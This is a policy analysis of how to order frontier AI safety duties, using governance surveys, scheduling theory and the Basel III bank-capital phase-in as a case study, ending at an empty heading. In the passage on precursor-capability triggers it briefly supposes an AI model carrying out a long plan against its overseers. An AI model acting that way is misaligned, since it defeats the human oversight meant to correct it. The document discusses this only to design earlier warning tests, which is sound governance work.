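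At the start of 2026, nobody had carried out an embedded assessment of a frontier developer. By September, evaluators had completed two, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host more. Someone drafting an evaluation duty at the end of 2026 can learn from these assessments, which is a reason to wait. But one of the two happened because a serious incident had already occurred. Capability tests also became less informative over the same months, so knowledge about how to measure models grew more slowly than knowledge about how to inspect companies.

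### How ready governments are

The widest survey of present capacity is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It covers 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, and uses public information up to 31 August 2026. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires incident reports, and grouped the answers under 22 indicators. They then gave each country a tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) to D, based on whether the key arrangements exist and, for many indicators, whether authorities have used them. Countries in the top two tiers have what the survey calls "relatively stable arrangements".

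| Function | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% |
| Red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its flaws) and system-level evaluation | Fewer than 40% |
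| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | Around a quarter |
| Controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Incident reporting and cross-border notification are near the bottom of the survey's results, although both look easy because they amount to passing on a message. Its questions help explain why. For incident reporting, the researchers asked whether a country has an official channel, a legal duty to report and rules that cover near misses, and whether it can show that an authority handled particular incidents. For cross-border notification, they looked for information-sharing agreements that cover AI and joint exercises by several countries. If a reporting duty starts before a government has an office to handle the reports, those reports may go unread.

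The survey does not quite support a readiness-first order, though. It counts a legal duty to report as part of readiness, so a country may score badly simply because it has not passed the law. A government that waited for a better score before legislating could wait forever. A "no" in the survey also means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU law. An average over 24 countries is weak evidence about the few where companies train frontier models.

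Ziosi and colleagues describe gaps in the methods for assessing AI models. Evaluators have no agreed protocol for outside assessments and no rules on what the assessments should cover or how to publish and act on the results. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a test score. Many safeguards are so new that nobody knows how reliable they are. There is also no accepted way to combine separate risks into one verdict, so it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

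Some of these gaps need a decision more than research. Ziosi and colleagues class both the inconsistent use of risk thresholds and the lack of independent evaluators as failures of implementation. More time alone is unlikely to make the thresholds consistent, since each developer has reasons to keep its own. Someone with authority could choose a common threshold, as the aviation regulator did.

### Whether a delay gets used

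The main objection to waiting is that it removes the reason to prepare. Auditors need customers, and they may have few if companies have no duty to be audited. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of how an AI system's parts work together, gives this some support. More than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, most had no independent outside auditor, and over half of the documents did not say who the auditor should be. The review suggests that documents probably leave the auditor unspecified because there are no enforceable standards.

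Supporters of waiting reply that governments can pay for capacity directly. The UK AI Security Institute has no power to license models, yet its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference. The conference also says that safety research and red teaming have progressed unevenly because they depend on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment, all of which public money can provide. Shared tests and trained auditors would also help small companies, which could not pay for them alone.

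The reply is convincing for tests, standards and staff, but less so for access, because a government can fund an excellent laboratory and still have no right to examine an unreleased model. Both embedded assessments took place because a company agreed to them, and the UK institute's tests also depend on consent. Public investment can therefore replace part of what a duty does, but it cannot compel a company to give access.

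A government that delays a safety requirement should be able to show that it used the time to prepare. If the requirement is outside evaluation before release, the evidence would be fairly concrete.

| What is missing now | Good evidence of preparation | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | More organisations have completed months-long audits with inside access | More firms call themselves AI auditors |
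| A threshold | One published limit applies to every developer | Each company revises its own framework |
| A known error | Independent teams test the same model and reach the same verdict | Researchers publish new tests that nobody has repeated |
| A consequence | A named official can stop a release and has rehearsed doing so | Officials promise further consultation |

Unless someone records how ready companies and regulators are before the delay begins, both sides will be able to claim success afterwards. The World Internet Conference plans to repeat its survey every year, which would give a rough baseline for governments if readers look at what authorities did as well as the laws they passed. Spending figures would also help. A legislature that postpones a duty for two years but gives the regulator no money to hire testers has not followed a readiness-first order, because its schedule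 does nothing to prepare companies or regulators.

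## Views that combine the two: risk reduced per unit of effort, triggers and interim rules

A government that uses a delay to train testers still has to tell them what to work on first. A risk-first order considers only how much harm each duty prevents, and a readiness-first order considers only how hard each duty is to implement. The obvious compromise is to start with the duty that prevents the most harm per month of work. Scheduling theory, the mathematics of ordering jobs, shows when this compromise is right.

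### Harm prevented per month of work

Suppose a single team must prepare every duty, one at a time. The harm that a duty would prevent continues until the duty takes effect. If outside evaluation would prevent 9 units of harm a month and takes effect after 10 months, 90 units of harm happen in the meantime. The best order minimizes the total of this harm across all the duties.

A factory has the same problem when several jobs wait for one machine and each costs money every day until it is finished. Smith (1956) showed in *Various optimizers for single-stage production* that the factory minimizes the total cost by dividing each job's daily cost of waiting by the number of days the job takes, then doing the jobs in order from the highest ratio to the lowest.

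The proof, which Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues (2020) set out in a chapter of *Elements of Scheduling*, compares two consecutive duties. Suppose duty A prevents *a* units of harm a month and takes *s* months of work, and duty B, which comes straight after it, prevents *b* units a month and takes *t* months. If they swap places, B takes effect *s* months earlier, which prevents *b* × *s* more units of harm, and A takes effect *t* months later, which allows *a* × *t* more. The timing of every other duty stays the same. The swap therefore reduces harm whenever *b* × *s* is greater than *a* × *t*, or equivalently when *b*/*t* is greater than *a*/*s*. Any order in which a lower ratio comes just before a higher one can be improved this way, so the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

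Here is an invented example with three duties.

| Duty | Harm prevented each month | Months of work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and incident reports | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Outside evaluation | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Weight security | 10 | 24 | 0.42 |

With a risk-first order, security takes effect in month 24, evaluation in month 34 and the reports in month 38. The accumulated harm is 10 × 24 + 9 × 34 + 2 × 38, or 622 units.

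| Order | When the duties take effect | Accumulated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-first | Security month 24, evaluation month 34, reports month 38 | 622 |
| Easiest-first | Reports month 4, evaluation month 14, security month 38 | 514 |
| By the ratio | Evaluation month 10, reports month 14, security month 38 | 498 |

The risk-first order does badly because security occupies the team for two years while everything else waits. The easiest-first order does nearly as well as the ratio order, which differs only in putting evaluation before the reports. That swap brings evaluation forward by 4 months, saving 36 units, and delays the reports by 10 months, adding 20.

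If security prevented 40 units of harm a month instead of 10, ranking by the ratio would put it first, as the risk-first order does. Accumulated harm would then be 1,342 units, against 1,654 for easiest-first. The ranking switches at 21.6 units a month, so two people who accept the same method can want opposite schedules because they disagree about how much harm security prevents.

People who rank requirements by risk reduced per unit of effort don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is overall. Someone who thinks all three harms are a hundred times smaller gets the same order, because every ratio shrinks by the same factor. The relative size of the harms does matter, for example how much worse a stolen model is than an untested one.

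### When the estimates are wrong

Estimates of the work involved are likely to be poor, and a reporting duty that looks like four months of work may take years. Khan (2026) gives an example from an easier field in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

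Ayalon and Cohen (2026), in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, bound the effect of such mistakes. If jobs can take up to α times as long as predicted, the total under Smith's rule is at most √α times the total for a planner who knew the true times. No deterministic method using the same predictions has a better guarantee. If outside evaluation in the example takes 40 months instead of the predicted 10, a team that keeps to its original order ends up with 1,128 units of harm, about 25% more than the 900 under the best order in hindsight. The theorem's upper limit in this case is twice the best total.

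The same bound covers mistakes about harm. Lawler and colleagues set an exercise showing that the total stays the same if you swap each job's penalty for waiting with its length and reverse the order. The guarantee is weaker here because the mistakes may be much larger. If a planner could rate one harm ten times too high and another ten times too low, α is 100 and the bound allows a total ten times the best possible. Smith's rule is a sensible way to limit the effect of errors in a timetable, but it can't settle a deep disagreement about which dangers are real.

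### Which capacity the duties share

If separate teams could prepare all three duties at once, the reports would take effect in month 4, evaluation in month 10 and security in month 24, and the accumulated harm would be 338 units. The trade-off in the example exists only because the duties share one team. Choosing the best of the three orders instead of the worst reduces accumulated harm by 124 units, and using separate teams reduces it by another 160.

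A second team would achieve most of that. One team could work on security while the other did evaluation and then the reports, for a total of 358. With more than one team, Smith's ranking doesn't always give the best schedule, but Ayalon and Cohen cite an older result showing that its total is at most about 21% above the best possible if the times are right.

The duties draw only partly on the same people. Weight security mostly needs the companies' own engineers, incident reports need people at the regulator to read them, and evaluation needs outside testers, who are scarce. A legislator who wants to delay security requirements because the tests for dangerous capabilities are immature should be able to name the people both duties need. If there are none, there is no reason for the delay.

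This also explains the advice to start the longest task first. In the two-team version, work on security begins on the first day, and everything is in force after 24 months. If the security team did the reports first, security would not be ready until 28 months had passed. The longest task can therefore start first even if it takes effect last. A law could apply this by requiring each company to submit a security plan immediately and meet the full standard two years later.

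Khan calls OpenAI's framework, which reads like a list of obligations, "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Published frameworks and transparency reports could begin quickly because templates exist, but the evaluations and audits depend on methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to build. Cancelling state AI laws takes a single clause. In her account, if Congress passed the quick parts first, the state laws would be gone before the federal rules replacing them could work. A legislature could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal evaluator is operating.

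### Prerequisites, rising risk and duties that can be split

Smith's rule assumes that the duties can come in any order. But if outsiders cannot evaluate a model until the company has published a framework to test it against, the reports must come before evaluation. Lawler and colleagues show that, in simple cases like this one, a planner can treat the two as a single job. Together they prevent 11 units a month for 14 months of work, a ratio of 0.79, so they come before security. This makes easiest-first the best order, at 514.

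A different prerequisite reverses the result. Companies may refuse to let evaluators look deep inside a model until they have secured it against theft. If security must come before evaluation, the two together prevent 19 units in 34 months, a ratio of 0.56, just above the 0.50 for the reports. The risk-first order is then best, at 622. The harms and the months are the same in all three versions of the example, so the disagreement between the two camps may depend on which duties must come before others.

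The rule also assumes that the harm stays constant, while the risk from AI may be growing. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in some complex systems the costs of delay multiply, so that acting late can be many times more expensive than acting early. Lawler and colleagues give a ranking for payments that lose value over time, and with the sign reversed it also works for harm that grows. A duty that prevents *w* units a month and takes *m* months gets the score

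*w* / (1 − e^(−*gm*)),

where *g* is the monthly growth rate. If growth is very slow, this ranks the duties exactly as Smith's ratio does. If it is very fast, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 for every duty, and the ranking depends on harm alone, as in a risk-first order. So the two simple orders are not equally far from the truth at every speed, and faster growth favours the risk-first side. In the example, if every harm doubled each year, security would move ahead of the reports but stay behind evaluation. It would take first place only if the harms doubled about every three months.

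The largest gain in the example comes from splitting a duty. Much of the protection against theft may come from ordinary measures such as limiting who can copy the weights. If the first 6 months of security work prevent 6 of the 10 units and the other 18 months prevent the remaining 4, the two parts prevent 1.0 and 0.22 units per month of work. Basic security then goes first, followed by evaluation, the reports and advanced security, and the accumulated harm falls from 498 to 372. No reordering of whole duties could reduce it that far, which is the main argument for requirements that tighten over time.

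The months in the example measure only preparation, not running costs, so a duty that is quick to write but costs every company millions of dollars a year could come first. A planner would have to subtract the running costs from the harm prevented before calculating any ratio, and people who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about the result.

### A weak rule now or a better one later

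The scheduling model also assumes that each duty is adopted in its final form. Legislators often have to choose between a weak version now and a better one later, and the weak one may become permanent. Let *e*₀ be the share of harm the weak rule prevents and *e*₁ the share the better rule prevents. The better rule will be ready in *T* years, the government cares about the next *H* years, and *q* is the probability that the weak rule, once adopted, blocks the better one.

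Acting now prevents *e*₀ of the harm during the first *T* years, when there would otherwise be no rule. If the weak rule then sticks, the country loses the difference between the two rules in each of the remaining years. Acting now is better if

*e*₀ × *T* > *q* × (*H* − *T*) × (*e*₁ − *e*₀).

Suppose the weak rule prevents 20% of the harm, the better one prevents 50% but is two years away, and the government looks seven years ahead. Adopting the weak rule now prevents 0.4 of a year's harm in the first two years. If it then stays in place instead of the better rule, it allows an extra 0.3 of a year's harm in each of the next five years, or 1.5 in total. The government should act now if the probability of this is below about 0.27.

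This may understate the case for acting now, because it assumes that a government which waits will get its better rule. If there is a one-in-five chance that it gets no rule at all, the limit rises from 0.27 to 0.6. Growing risk lowers the limit, because more of the harm then falls in the later years, when a weak rule might still be in place. If harm doubles every three years, the limit falls to about 0.11, and if it doubles every year, to less than 0.02. Fast growth is therefore a reason both to prepare the most protective duties early and to be wary of a weak rule that could become permanent. The formula treats harm in different years as interchangeable, but better security in the fifth year can't undo a theft in the first. For irreversible harms, the early years therefore matter more than the formula allows. The formula also ignores the cost of complying with either rule.

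*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) simulates the gap between how fast people adopt a technology and how fast institutions catch up, using dates from the EU's AI Act. In the simulation, passing the law a year earlier cut the total burden on society by 64%, while halving the two-year rollout cut it by 30%. The first change moves the midpoint of the rollout forward by a year and the second by six months, so a month gained is worth about the same either way. These results seem to favour speed, but the simulation changes only the timing and doesn't model whether a law written early is a worse law, which *q* is meant to capture.

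Nobody can measure *q* in advance, but legislators can lower it, or reduce the damage if a weak rule sticks. The bipartisan draft of June 2026, for example, paired its override of state laws with federal requirements on transparency, incident reports and audits. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill. The override would have ended after three years, so a weak federal rule could have blocked stronger state rules only for that long. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let states keep their authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, though somebody would have to decide whether the law was strong enough. Even a strong federal law would displace state law only in the functions that Congress chose to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and courts would resolve doubts in favour of the states.

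An interim code is a weak rule with a planned successor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, shows companies a way to comply until harmonised standards exist. Temporary rules can change what companies build, as when American carmakers fitted catalytic converters in 1975 to meet an interim limit. An interim code is less likely to become permanent if the law names its successor and sets an expiry date. A regulator can also have the power to revise the code, although this is slow. Khan points out that American agencies must publish a proposed change to a binding rule, take comments on it and give reasons. She thinks this is worth the time, because open consultation makes it harder for the most technically capable companies to rewrite the rules in their own favour.

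### Requirements that tighten

Belfield gives the most detailed answer to what the first step should be when a duty is split into steps. He starts with items that companies would only have to report to the government, then turns each into something the government can check and eventually refuse.

| Subject | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the government before a very large training run | Submit a risk assessment, then get approval in advance |
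| Security | Describe the protections in place | Meet stricter written standards, with help from intelligence agencies against state attackers |
| Data centres | Report large sites and large foreign cloud jobs | Give auditors anonymised usage data, then admit inspectors |
| Release | Share the company's own safety tests | Accept independent tests, then get approval to release |

The first steps take little effort, and each helps with the next. A regulator that receives notices of training runs knows how many risk assessments it will have to read, and can hire accordingly. Belfield would make access to large numbers of advanced AI chips depend on taking part, which gives companies a reason to accept the later steps. The plan depends on his assumption that progress will continue to require ever more computing power, because the size of a company's training runs determines whether the rules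 apply to it. He accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if that stopped being true.

The leading companies now propose their own sequences of requirements, which end at different points. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a path from transparency and independent evaluation to government power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified outsiders to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wants this to work like aviation regulation, where inspectors check aircraft before they fly. OpenAI's framework would also make evaluation before release mandatory, but Khan notes that the evaluator could not block a model, and that a company could release one if the evaluator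 missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the evaluator's staffing. It could still be a reasonable first step if the law later required companies to wait until the evaluation was finished.

A requirement can also become more specific over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a law begin with broad principles, for example that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor compliance while the government urgently builds its own expertise, and specific rules would follow as good practice emerges. This combines the two orders, because the law covers the most serious risks from the start, as the risk-first camp wants, but doesn't prescribe precise methods until somebody knows what they should be.

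Some duties could be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues think a law can already list the information developers must report about their models. Security rules should fall somewhere between specific and general, since national security agencies know a great deal about attackers but less about attacks specific to AI. Rules against misuse should stay general, because the best techniques keep changing.

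Schuett and colleagues list several assumptions behind their proposal. The most important is that a regulator finds it much easier to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules itself. That is plausible for security, where a regulator can hire people to attempt a break-in. It is doubtful for safety cases, because judging one takes much of the same knowledge as writing one, and a regulator without that knowledge would again get compliance only on paper. American nuclear regulation mostly went the other way, starting with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and moving towards principles later. Schuett and colleagues accept that a rule-heavy start might be better if adequate safety measures already existed and others could develop them as well as the companies can.

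### Dates or triggers

Belfield expects the steps to tighten as AI becomes more capable and dangerous, but someone has to decide when each one begins. Starting a step on a set date leaves it uncertain how dangerous the models will be by then, while a trigger, which starts the step at a set level of danger, leaves the date uncertain. Economists compare policies in a similar way for pollution, where a tax fixes the price of emissions and a cap fixes the quantity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the comparison to rules on AI development, where "each rule fixes one outcome and lets another bear the uncertainty".

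A government could also control how fast the technology grows, so that the rules have time to keep up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about its technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and a regulator that does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The best protection against the worst case is a cap on the rate of scaling, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. Of the policies that give this protection, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, which matters after so many postponed deadlines. However, this is a mathematical result about an idealised company, and a real cap would need a measure of scale that companies could not get around.

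Measurement is the weak point of triggers too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp line, and that choosing the line requires a compromise between what matters and what can be measured. Belfield explains that governments use computing power as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they can count it before training begins. Brundage and colleagues add that even a measure of general ability can miss a model that is mediocre at most things but has learned something dangerous from specialised data.

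A model might cross a threshold without anyone noticing if the test is too easy, or if the developer runs it too late or not at all. The duty that should have applied would then not start. The complexity paper warns that clear evidence of a crossed threshold may arrive only once intervention has become more expensive or less effective.

Supporters of triggers reply that they should be set to go off earlier. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes a more precise version of the companies' safety frameworks, with triggers based on "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. For example, a model must be able to keep track of a long task before it can carry out a long plan against its overseers. Testing for these smaller skills, which Pistillo also calls "penultimate redlines", gives a warning before the model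 has the dangerous one. He wants experts to agree on a common list, so that every company tests for the same things and outsiders can check the results.

He acknowledges that the list may be incomplete, that experts may disagree about which skills lead to disaster, and that an international standard usually takes about three years to write, which is a long time in this field. He proposes starting with the skills that experts already agree on, through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and letting the standards bodies refine the list afterwards. This would put early triggers in place sooner, but the first list would come from the companies it is meant to bind.

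*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which plans for a government-led effort to build very powerful AI, adds a second safeguard, a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that a developer must report and those that would force a pause. Zhang and colleagues point out that such reports also give regulators time to prepare for an emergency.

The law could also shift the burden of uncertainty to developers by applying a trigger whenever a developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was too imprecise to show whether the model exceeded a 24-hour threshold. A trigger based on the upper end of the interval would apply in that case, but one based on the best estimate would not. Using the upper end would cause more false alarms, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests, since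 a narrower interval would prevent some false alarms.

How large the buffer must be depends on how long the duty takes to prepare. Suppose the dangerous ability doubles every four months. A duty that takes 4 months to prepare needs a trigger at half the dangerous level, and one that takes 10 months needs it at less than a fifth. Weight security, which takes 24 months, would need a trigger at one sixty-fourth of that level, which models nobody worries about would set off. A duty that takes this long to prepare needs a fixed date rather than a trigger. Triggers suit measures that a company can prepare in advance and switch on within weeks, such as closer monitoring or a more limited release.

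Pistillo would connect the triggers to safety cases. If a model might have one of the listed skills and the company could not make a convincing case that the model was safe, the company would have to contain it and could not scale it up or release it. He cites an estimate that frontier companies have less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases, and that they probably would not pause without them. He therefore suggests introducing this last commitment gradually. Companies would first write safety cases and publish what they can, and only later base decisions on them.

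A company that writes its own trigger can also change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised its scaling policy in May 2025, outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but nobody outside the company had the power to object or demand a justification. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The number of versions doesn't show whether the policy became stricter or looser, and a policy about a fast-moving technology should change often. But a company that can move its own threshold shortly before a model reaches it has not really committed to that threshold. A law could let the regulator make the changes instead, and require companies to follow the old threshold until the new one takes effect.

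## Do long phase-ins work? The Basel III timetable from 2010 to 2019

A requirement that takes years to prepare for needs a fixed date, but a distant date may not make companies prepare. They could use the years to build what they lack, or they could put the work off until the deadline is close and then ask for more time. Bank supervisors tried a long schedule after the financial crisis of 2007–09, raising capital requirements in small yearly steps that ended in 2019.

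### The timetable

On 12 September 2010, the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee agreed on the core of Basel III. According to the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital standards* (2010), a bank's common equity would have to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, up from 2%. A "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5% would bring the total to 7%. A bank that falls into the buffer does not break the rules, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses that tighten as it gets closer to the minimum.

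Basel III also tightened the definition of equity by requiring banks to deduct items that might not absorb losses in a crisis, such as certain tax assets and large stakes in other financial firms. A separate rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, required each bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash likely to flow out over 30 days of stress. The 2010 announcement gave only a start date of 2015 for this ratio. Before it took effect, supervisors decided to set the requirement at 60% initially and raise it in equal steps to 100% (Basel Committee, 2015).

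| From 1 January | Minimum common equity | Conservation buffer | Total | Share of deductions applied | Liquidity coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% | 0% | none |
| 2014 | 4.0% | none | 4.0% | 20% | none |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% | 40% | 60% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% | 70% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% | 90% |
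| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 100% | 100% |

For the capital ratio, supervisors started with the levels banks could most easily meet. The Basel Committee's *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2011* estimated that large banks needed €38.8 billion in extra equity for all of them to reach 4.5%, and €485.6 billion for all to reach 7%. The steps from 2013 to 2015, which raised the minimum to 4.5%, therefore dealt with about 8% of the gap. Supervisors did schedule one early step by importance. Tougher requirements for trading, derivatives and securitisation, where banks had lost heavily in the crisis, were due at the end of 2011.

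The phase-in was slow because of fears of a credit squeeze. A bank can raise its capital ratio by adding equity or by lending less, and in 2010 governments badly wanted banks to lend. A year earlier, in its *Comprehensive response to the global banking crisis*, the Basel Committee had promised a phase-in that "does not impede the recovery of the real economy". To comply, banks needed money rather than new inventions, and the schedule gave them time to save it out of profits.

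The schedule probably also helped the Committee reach a deal. According to Third World Resurgence, in July 2010 Germany was the only one of the Committee's 27 member countries to reserve its position until the others had settled the levels of the requirements and the phase-in. Analysts thought at the time that most American banks already met the new standards, while some European banks would have to raise capital.

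Supervisors used the phase-in to learn about newer measures. One was the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them for risk. Supervisors monitored it from 2011 and ran it alongside the existing rules from 2013. Banks had to publish it from 2015, and it was due to become binding in 2018, after a final adjustment.

A bank can stay weak for years under a slow schedule without missing a requirement. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €8 billion of common equity, of which the new rules deduct €3 billion. Under the final definition its ratio is 5%, well short of the final requirement of 7%. If its country had no such deductions before, the bank reports 8% in 2013. In 2016 it reports 6.2%, which is still above the required 5.125%. It first falls short in 2017, with 5.6% against 5.75%, so it could have done nothing for six years after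 the announcement and still complied.

The timetable had some protection against this. Old types of capital instrument lost recognition gradually over ten years, but this applied only to instruments issued before the day of the announcement, so banks could not stock up on them. Countries could set shorter schedules. Banks that met the minimum but not the 7% were to retain enough profit to reach it "as soon as reasonably possible". Wayne Byres, then the Committee's secretary general, called the approach "hasten slowly", according to WatersTechnology's *Basel Group Lays Out Long-Term Rules Plans*.

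### Four years early

Most large banks met the final requirements before the phase-in ended. The Basel Committee regularly collected figures from about 100 large international banks and calculated their capital ratios as if the final rules were already in force. The gap in the table below is the extra common equity these banks needed to reach 7%, or 7% plus a surcharge for the largest.

| Date | Gap (€ billion) |
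|---|---|
| June 2011 | 485.6 |
| December 2011 | 374.1 |
| December 2012 | 115.0 |
| June 2013 | 57.5 |
| December 2013 | 15.1 |
| June 2014 | 3.9 |
| December 2014 | 0 |

By the end of 2014, four years ahead of schedule, every large bank in the Basel Committee's sample met the final Basel III capital target, and their average capital ratio was 11.1%, according to the Committee. Banks were early on liquidity too. Before the 60% liquidity requirement took effect, 85% of the banks in the wider sample already had a ratio of 100% or more. The improvement in capital also lasted. According to the Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*, large banks held €3,029 billion of common equity, up 152% since June 2011.

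The usual explanation for banks' early compliance is that investors demanded it. After 2008, banks' lenders and shareholders wanted to know which banks could survive another crisis. The final ratio was public from 2010, so they could compare banks by it and ignore the interim steps. That year, central bank economists wrote that banks might move early to prove their strength to the markets, particularly if competitors did the same. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022), which covers the period up to 2019, fits this explanation. It reports that the cost of both debt and equity fell for banks that complied, and fell most for those that had started with low ratios.

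Supervisors were also pushing banks to move faster. In October 2011 European leaders agreed that their banks should reach a 9% equity ratio by the end of June 2012, as APRA, Australia's bank regulator, noted. This gave banks only eight months, though it used an older and looser definition of equity. The gap in the table shrank by €259 billion during 2012, more than half of the original total. The totals do not separate European banks from the rest, but some of the early compliance that looks voluntary was probably a response to the faster European deadline.

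The 2022 evaluation also found that ratios rose more at the banks furthest from meeting the new requirements, which suggests that the rules had an effect beyond a general trend. But investors would have pressed the weakest banks hardest in any case, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from that of market pressure.

Banks reached the new capital ratios mostly by retaining profits. *How have banks adjusted to higher capital requirements?* (2013) found this at 82 large banks between 2009 and 2012, and Money and Banking's *Higher capital requirements didn't slow the economy* (2014) attributes two-thirds of the increase to retained profits and one-third to newly issued capital. It is less clear whether borrowers paid for the increase. The 2013 study found that wider lending margins helped banks build capital, while Money and Banking found that margins were narrower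 in 2013 than before the crisis.

### What a faster schedule would have cost

In 2010 the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, asked the Macroeconomic Assessment Group, made up of economists from central banks and regulators in 15 countries, to estimate the cost of the transition. The group published an interim report, *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), in August and a final report in December.

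The interim report explains the mechanism with a simplified example of a bank that pays 5% on its deposits and debt and 15% on its capital. If capital replaces debt worth 1% of the bank's assets, its funding costs rise by 0.10 percentage points. Loans are two-thirds of its assets, so if the bank passes the whole cost on to borrowers, loan rates rise by 0.15 points. Borrowers then invest and spend a little less, and output falls by roughly 0.15%.

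For the final report, the group ran 97 simulations of an eight-year transition and took the median. It assumed that banks started at 5.7%, the average for large banks at the end of 2009, and had to reach 7%. It used the interim results for the shorter schedules.

| Years taken to reach 7% | Largest fall in output | When the fall is largest | Annual growth lost until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29% | After 2.5 years | 0.11 points |
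| 4 | 0.25% | After 4.5 years | 0.05 points |
| 8 | 0.22% | After 8.75 years | 0.03 points |

A schedule four times as long reduces the largest loss by only about a quarter. In the interim report, the group had already found that going from four years to six "makes little difference". The Institute of International Finance, a banking trade body, expected a two-point rise in capital and other reforms to leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower after five years, while the group's comparable figure was 0.38%. The trade body had assumed, among other things, that banks would otherwise have gone back to borrowing as heavily as before the crisis.

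These costs are small next to the cost of a crisis. Linear interpolation between the group's estimates gives a rough total loss over 12 years of 2.0% of one year's output for the two-year schedule and 1.5% for the eight-year one. The faster schedule therefore costs about 0.5% more, while Esho and colleagues cite a loss of 35% for the median crisis in a high-income country. The faster schedule is worth it if having the capital earlier lowers the chance of a crisis during the transition by at least about 1.5 percentage points.

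That calculation relies on median results, which may be too optimistic in a bad year. In models where banks also ration credit, the four-year loss per point of capital was 0.32%, twice the median of 0.16% across all models. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group also thought a longer transition would help in ways its models left out, for example by giving markets time to absorb new bank shares.

### When requirements rose quickly

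The first Basel accord, which supervisors agreed on in 1988, set a minimum of 8% for total capital from the end of 1992, with an interim minimum of 7.25% from the end of 1990. American bank lending slumped in those years, and many people blamed the new rules. Ben Bernanke and Cara Lown, in *The Credit Crunch* (1991), found that a shortage of capital had held back some lending, but that weak demand for loans in the recession mattered more. Allen Berger and Gregory Udell (1994) found little support for the idea that the risk-based rules had caused banks to swap loans for government bonds. The four-year phase-in, with one interim step, seems to have done limited harm, though it is hard to separate the effects of the rules from those of the recession.

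Europe's 2011 exercise is better evidence because researchers could compare similar banks. The European Banking Authority applied the 9% target to the largest banks in each country, so a medium-sized bank could be covered in a small country and exempt in a large one. Reint Gropp, Thomas Mosk, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix (2019) found that the covered banks raised their capital ratios by cutting risk-weighted assets rather than by adding equity. These banks lent less to companies and households, and firms that relied on them grew more slowly. The Basel timetable was meant to avoid this kind of credit squeeze. The exercise took place during a government debt crisis, however, which would have made new equity unusually expensive.

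The slower Basel schedule did less damage. The 2022 evaluation found "no robust evidence and only some indication" that banks with lower starting ratios expanded their lending more slowly, and total lending grew in most countries. However, most of its data come from calm years with low interest rates. *Banks and capital requirements* (Cohen and Scatigna, 2016), which studied 101 large banks, also found that lending grew on average after the crisis but shrank among European banks.

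### The case against long transitions

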